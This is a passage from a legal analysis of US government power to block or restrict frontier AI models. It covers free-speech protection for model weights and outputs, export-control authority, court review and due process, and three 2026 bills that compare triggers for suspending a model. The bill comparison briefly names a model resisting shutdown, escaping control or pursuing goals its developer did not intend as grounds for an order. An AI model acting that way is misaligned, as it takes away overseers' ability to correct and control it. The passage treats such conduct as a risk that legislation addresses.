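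Other specialists disagree. In a 2024 comment to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a group of academics warned that courts might find that export controls on weights raise a First Amendment problem. Rozenshtein criticises that comment. After the June 2026 export order, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, applied the "code is speech" principle to language models and argued that freedom of expression requires access to such tools.

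EFF's argument would hold even if nobody read the weights, because the First Amendment can protect the tools used to produce speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink because it burdened the press. Mark and Scher acknowledge a similar objection to their own view, based on the fact that a language model's function is to produce expression. Rozenshtein also accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, but he replies that most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. That reply is convincing for ordinary customers, but less so for a researcher who needs to examine a model's internal workings or a newspaper that will not send confidential documents to an AI company's computers.

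Rozenshtein makes another exception for someone who publishes weights mainly to make a point, such as opposition to AI regulation. A court would then apply something close to intermediate scrutiny, as it does when people burn draft cards to protest a war.

A court that followed Krause might find that weights are not speech when a company releases them for people to run. If it instead followed *Junger*, it might treat weights as protected speech, although that case concerned only readable source code. It would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a restriction based on what the model can do. The government would have a good chance of winning under either approach if it could show that the danger was real.

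### A model's answers

There are three ways to argue that a model's answers are speech, and each relies on a different person's rights. The developer may have expressed its values by choosing how the model responds. A user who asks a model to draft a leaflet is using it as a tool to speak. And people have a right to receive information, even from a source with no rights of its own. The Supreme Court relied on that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

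Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI speech is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what a model may output. EFF gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration, which might be lawful if the First Amendment did not cover their answers.

The legal scholar Peter Salib, the best-known opponent of this view, argues that a model's answers are nobody's speech, because the developer does not know what the model will output and the user did not write it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). She distinguished an algorithm that applies its owner's instructions from an AI tool left to determine which posts are hateful, and asked whether any human had made an expressive choice in the second situation.

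Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to produce, but does not yet give the model rights of its own. They note that having a listener may not be enough to make something speech, since a person can hear a tree fall without the crash being speech. Their position works well for a leaflet someone writes with a model, but is harder to apply to an AI agent that works for hours and writes messages its user never asked for or saw.

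The first prominent ruling on whether chatbot output is speech left the question open. A mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which would matter only if the output was speech. The law firm Davis+Gilbert says the company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway was not convinced, because people speak to players through video game characters. The case later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes, so she never had to decide the question.

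A case in Minnesota may produce a clearer ruling. Since August 2026 the state has barred companies from letting people use their software to make realistic nude images of identifiable people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law bans speech and the tools for making it. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it faced immediate and irreparable harm. The judge did not decide the First Amendment question. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement during xAI's appeal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is little guide to how the judges will rule. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects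 the appeal to clarify some of the limits on regulating AI, including what a company must know before a state can hold it liable.

Courts have had less difficulty when a person posts something made with AI, since that person is clearly the speaker. According to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*, a federal judge in California struck down a state law requiring labels on digitally altered election material, and the state has appealed.

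If a model's answers are speech, a rule against answers on a particular subject would face strict scrutiny. That could include a rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon, although the government would have an excellent reason for it. A model's actions, such as sending commands that break into a computer, are different because *Corley* held that instructions to a computer are not speech. The government could prohibit the break-in without restricting what the model says about computer security.

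### How far the Supreme Court defers on national security

The government is much more likely to win if it can say that its restriction has nothing to do with content. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025.

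As in the 2020 cases, the government feared that China could obtain Americans' data and influence what they watched. The Court relied on the danger to data, which did not depend on what anyone said on the app. It assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions about national security. TikTok objected that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court accepted the government's view as a reasonable inference and did not require proof that China had already demanded it.

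That approach would help the government defend a ban on releasing weights. If officials said they feared that criminals would use the model in attacks, a court might accept a reasonable prediction before any attack had occurred. The case would help them less if they feared what the model would persuade people to believe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, praised the Court for not endorsing the government's argument about secret manipulation, because what one person considers manipulation another may consider editorial judgement.

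The ruling also has limits that matter for AI. The justices called it narrow and relied on the foreign adversary's control over the app. They were reviewing an Act of Congress, and they based their decision on public evidence, not on the classified material the government had filed. An American developer that received an unexplained letter from an agency could argue that its case differs on each of these points.

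The Court has deferred to the government even when a law restricted speech because of its content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, because the groups might use the training to gain time or legitimacy. Mark and Scher think the government could compare such training with releasing a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the law in *Holder* covered help given in coordination with a terrorist group and left people free to speak independently, whereas a company that publishes weights offers them to everyone.

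### The example company's method and weights

Suppose Congress has clearly authorised two orders against the example company, so only the First Amendment is in dispute. One order bars its researchers from publishing the paper describing their training method, and the other bars the company from releasing the weights.

The researchers would probably win the case about the paper. The government would have to show that publication would almost certainly cause immediate and irreparable harm. Its best evidence would be the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but readers of the paper would still have to build the model. The government's case would be weaker if competitors were close to finding the method themselves. If the researchers also published the training code, the outcome would be less certain, because the government could argue that it was restricting only what the code does.

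The company would probably lose the case about the weights. It would first have to persuade the court that releasing them was speech. If it succeeded, the government could cite its tests of the model to argue that anyone who downloaded the weights could use them to attack hospitals or banks. The government could also argue that the ban restricted little speech, because the company could still publish its paper and sell access to the model online. The company's best reply would be that equally capable weights were already public, or that a short delay would give software makers enough time to fix the flaws. Its case would be much stronger if officials' emails showed that they disliked the model's political answers or wanted to punish the company for criticising them.

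If courts protected only the right to publish the paper, secrecy would still be difficult. A criminal with a few rented computers could not do much with the paper, but a foreign government or a large competitor could use it to train a similar model and release that model's weights.

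## Did Congress grant these powers, and can a company get a court to decide?

Congress has not clearly given the executive branch the power to decide which frontier models Americans may use, and judges no longer have to accept an agency's view that an old statute grants that power. But it is hard for a company to get a ruling, because the main export law closes the usual route to court, the government can keep its evidence secret, and officials may withdraw an order before a court decides whether it was lawful. Three proposals from 2026 would create an express power to block a dangerous model, and they differ most on when a court gets involved.

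### How courts read old statutes

A statute can cover technology that did not exist when Congress passed it. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court explained that a statute's words keep the meaning they had at enactment, though new things can fall within that meaning. A data centre can therefore be a "facility" under a 1948 law. But an agency may not expand the meaning of the words to address a new danger.

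Until 2024, agencies had an advantage in these disputes because *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, as long as the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether fisheries officials could make herring boats pay for federal observers when the statute did not say. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was passed and has kept to it. Congress can also leave a decision to an agency's discretion, and a court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and gave sensible reasons.

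*Loper Bright* helps an AI company in a dispute over whether a foreigner's remote use of a model is an "export," because that is a question about the meaning of a word. BIS, the export bureau, would also struggle to claim that its view has been consistent, given its earlier position on cloud services. *Loper Bright* helps much less if the dispute is about how dangerous a model is.

The government could argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply in export cases. The Court relied mainly on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that tells judges to decide questions of law, and Congress exempted export controls from that section. A company would answer that the Court also relied on the much older principle, from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), that judges say what the law is.

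### Is control of frontier AI a major question?

When the government claims a power of vast significance, the major questions doctrine makes its task even harder. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had previously set limits that a plant could meet by running more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits that assumed a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power, and projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

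The Court ruled against the agency six to three. The word "system" could cover almost anything, but the majority required "clear congressional authorization". The agency was relying on a little-used provision for the power to reorganise an industry, which it had never claimed before, and it had no special expertise in managing the electricity supply. Congress had also considered similar programmes several times and declined to enact them.

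An AI company could make most of the same points about control over releases. Before June 2026, nobody had used export controls to shut down a running model. BIS has expertise in trade, not in judging whether a product is safe for the public. Mark and Scher conclude that, under the doctrine, agencies will need new legislation before they can license frontier models. The company could also point out that Congress is still considering bills on the subject, but this is weak evidence because Congress has not voted any of them down.

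The government would reply that Congress writes national-security laws broadly on purpose, because it cannot foresee every threat. The Export Control Reform Act requires officials to identify "emerging and foundational technologies", which makes sense only if Congress expected the law to cover technologies it could not yet name. Justice Brett Kavanaugh supported this view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), writing that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But no other justice joined his opinion, and in the 2026 tariff case three justices refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine.

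Government lawyers would also say that restricting one company's models for 18 days is nothing like reorganising the electricity industry. The company would ask the court to look at the legal theory behind the order, because if remote use counts as an export, the Commerce Department could switch off almost any American software that foreigners use online.

The government's reply is convincing for an order that keeps model weights out of a hostile country, since Congress expects export officials to do that. It is much less convincing for a ban on releasing a model to Americans, because officials would then be using a trade law to license products at home.

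### Obstacles to a ruling

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally lets a company ask a court to set aside an agency's order as unlawful or arbitrary. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly everything officials do under it from the APA's rules on public notice and court review. Commerce can therefore impose a restriction by letter, and the recipient cannot bring the usual claim that the department acted arbitrarily.

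Civil penalties are an exception, because the department must hold a formal hearing before imposing them. A company could ignore the letter and raise its objections at that hearing, but the penalties it might face would grow in the meantime.

Other laws leave companies more room to sue than the export law does. The Defense Production Act exempts its orders from the APA's rulemaking procedures but not from court review, and TikTok used the APA to challenge the 2020 ban imposed under emergency economic powers. The president is not an "agency" under the APA, so a company challenging a presidential decision has to sue the officials who carry it out. An administration that could choose between several statutes would therefore have a reason to choose the export law.

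Secrecy makes a challenge harder in other ways. Customers and competitors cannot contest an unpublished letter they have never heard of. The company itself may not learn the reasons for the letter. If it sues, officials can rely on classified evidence or the state secrets privilege, and the company then has to rebut a claim of danger without being told what the danger is.

Judges also defer to the government's predictions about security. *Loper Bright* did not change this, because predicting what an attacker might do with a model is not interpreting a statute. A company is usually more likely to win if it accepts the government's account of the danger and argues that Congress did not authorize the government's response.

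Finally, a court may dismiss a lawsuit if the dispute ends before it rules. This could happen to Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June order, which the Commerce Department has lifted. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over his place on the No Fly List. The government removed him and promised not to put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that his case could continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. The Commerce Department promised even less when it lifted its order.

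### The claims that remain

The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, that courts can hear constitutional claims unless Congress very clearly bars them. Export cases have followed this rule. In *Karn*, the judge refused to review the State Department's decision to put the encryption disk on its control list, because Congress had barred such review, but he still ruled on the First Amendment claim.

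A company could argue that an order restricted speech, punished the company for its opinions or denied it due process. Officials' statements may be the best evidence of punishment. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But Hegseth did not issue the order, so Anthropic would have had to connect his hostility to the Commerce Department's decision.

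A company can also claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power Congress gave them. Courts sometimes hear this claim even when Congress has barred ordinary judicial review, but in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court made it very hard to win. The company must show that the agency acted entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

If Congress has not clearly said whether remote use of an AI model is an export, two legal doctrines lead to opposite results. The government should lose under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress, but win under the *ultra vires* standard, which requires the company to show a clear prohibition. No court appears to have decided which approach governs an export order on a model, and the choice could settle the case.

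The company could also seek compensation by claiming that the order was a taking. A successful claim would not get its product back, and the claim would be hard to win if the company kept its model and lost only some of its customers.

### What due process requires in a security case

The most useful precedent on due process is the D.C. Circuit's 2014 decision in *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners. In 2012 it bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, ordered Ralls to stop construction. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects.

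Ralls had answered the committee's questions and given it a presentation, but officials never told the company what worried them. The law also barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. The D.C. Circuit held that this did not prevent it from reviewing the procedure. Ralls owned the projects under state law, so before taking them away the government had to do three things:

- tell Ralls what action it was taking;
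- show Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the decision;
- give Ralls a chance to rebut that evidence.

The government did not have to disclose classified evidence or persuade the court that the wind farms were dangerous. The ruling came almost two years after Obama's order, and the two sides settled in 2015. Under *Ralls*, a company has a right to an explanation and a chance to reply, but this may not change the result.

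On that reasoning, a letter that takes effect in 90 minutes and does not explain the danger looks defective. The government could answer that due process allows officials to act first and listen afterwards in a real emergency. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The government could also argue that an export order differs from a forced sale, because the company keeps its model and nobody has a guaranteed right to trade with foreigners. The company could reply that it has existing contracts, and that it loses its American customers too if it must shut the service down. Even if the court accepted that the emergency was real, the company could insist on an explanation within days.

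### The example company: from the letter to the first ruling

Suppose the Commerce Department sends the example company an unpublished letter that bars all foreign nationals from using its model and says the reasons are classified. The timeline below is an estimate based on Anthropic's lawsuit in California, where the court suspended the Pentagon's designation 23 days after Hegseth signed it.

- Day 0: The letter arrives on a Friday evening. The company cannot identify its foreign users, so it shuts the service down for everyone.
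- Days 1 to 3: The company asks for the reasons and looks for lawyers with security clearances. It also prepares a lawsuit, and it may have to file parts of it under seal.
- Days 4 to 6: It sues and asks for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts up to 14 days. The government replies that the export law bars the case.
- Days 7 to 20: If the judge refuses the restraining order, both sides file evidence for a preliminary injunction. The government gives the judge a classified statement that the company cannot read.
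- About day 23: The judge rules on the injunction, and the losing side appeals.

A judge could rule on the restraining order within the first week, but might well refuse to do so without seeing the evidence. To win an injunction, the company must show that it is likely to succeed, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest are in its favour. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), which set out that test, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar because the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales.

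Suppose the service earns $10 million a day. If the company bargains and gets the service back after 18 days, as Anthropic did, it loses $180 million. If it sues, it might have an even chance of winning on day 23, and otherwise might wait about 200 days for a final ruling, roughly as long as Anthropic waited in the D.C. Circuit. The average wait would then be about 112 days, costing $1.1 billion even if the company eventually wins. It probably could not recover that money from the government.

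The company could sue and bargain at the same time, and a lawsuit might strengthen its bargaining position. But officials could refuse to lift the order unless the company dropped the case. They may also ask for promises about later models, as they did in June. The company would still have good reason to accept these terms.

### Three proposals for a clear power to block models

Rozenshtein argued in June that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set standards and a process. The Center for American Progress described two House bills introduced in July as early attempts to do so.

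The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown.

The third proposal is a draft by Anthropic that Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The judge would sit in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that the court's order would last 45 days.

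| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
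| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days at a time, renewable | No limit | 45 days |
| Court role | Reviews final orders, but not the first 45-day order | Reviews an order if the company petitions within 60 days | Must approve the block beforehand |
| Status | In a House committee | Introduced in the House | Not introduced; under revision |

The FRONTIER Act would give a company much more procedural protection than an export letter does. The secretary would have to explain the order and say what would end it. If the company asked for a hearing within ten days, the secretary would have to decide within another 30 days, prove that adequate evidence supported the order, and hand over all the information behind it. The hearing clause has no exception for classified evidence, so it would require more disclosure than *Ralls* does.

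But a company could wait longer for a judge under the bill than it does now. No court could review the initial 45-day order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the first order lapse, no court could decide whether it had been lawful. The June restrictions on Anthropic would have gone unreviewed for this reason. The bill preserves claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It does not mention claims that a particular order punished a company for its speech, although a court might allow one under *Webster*.

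The trigger is also looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A strict judge might insist on signs that an attack was near, but the definition does not clearly require them.

Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. Commerce could not then use an export letter for that purpose. Officials might try to get around the clause by citing a smaller danger or a different purpose, such as keeping a model from foreign spies.

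The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with the example company's more efficient method might fall outside the law.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only after an incident, so it would not help the government stop a dangerous model before its release. The example company's model can exploit software flaws, but that ability alone would not justify an order. After an incident, the power would be broad, because a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which could describe fairly minor misbehaviour. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days.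 The order would stay in force during that time, and the company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying it. The bill would not stop the government from using export letters as well.

Anthropic's draft does the opposite and resembles the film-licensing rules in *Freedman v. Maryland*, which require the censor to go to court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

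Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and sees it as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. The draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, so its effect would depend on how quickly a court could act. Judges can act quickly when the danger seems great, as Judge Warren did when he restrained *The Progressive* one day after the government sued. But he only had to assess an article, and a judge assessing a frontier model might have to choose between experts who disagree about what it can do. If the company was about to publish the model's weights, even a short delay could make the case pointless.

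None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one of the bill's sponsors wanted the committee to take it up that month, but no vote appears to have followed. Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Anthropic shared its draft with only a few congressional offices, according to a statement by its head of federal affairs reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

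Semafor described a different bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were still drafting it and had not released the text. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
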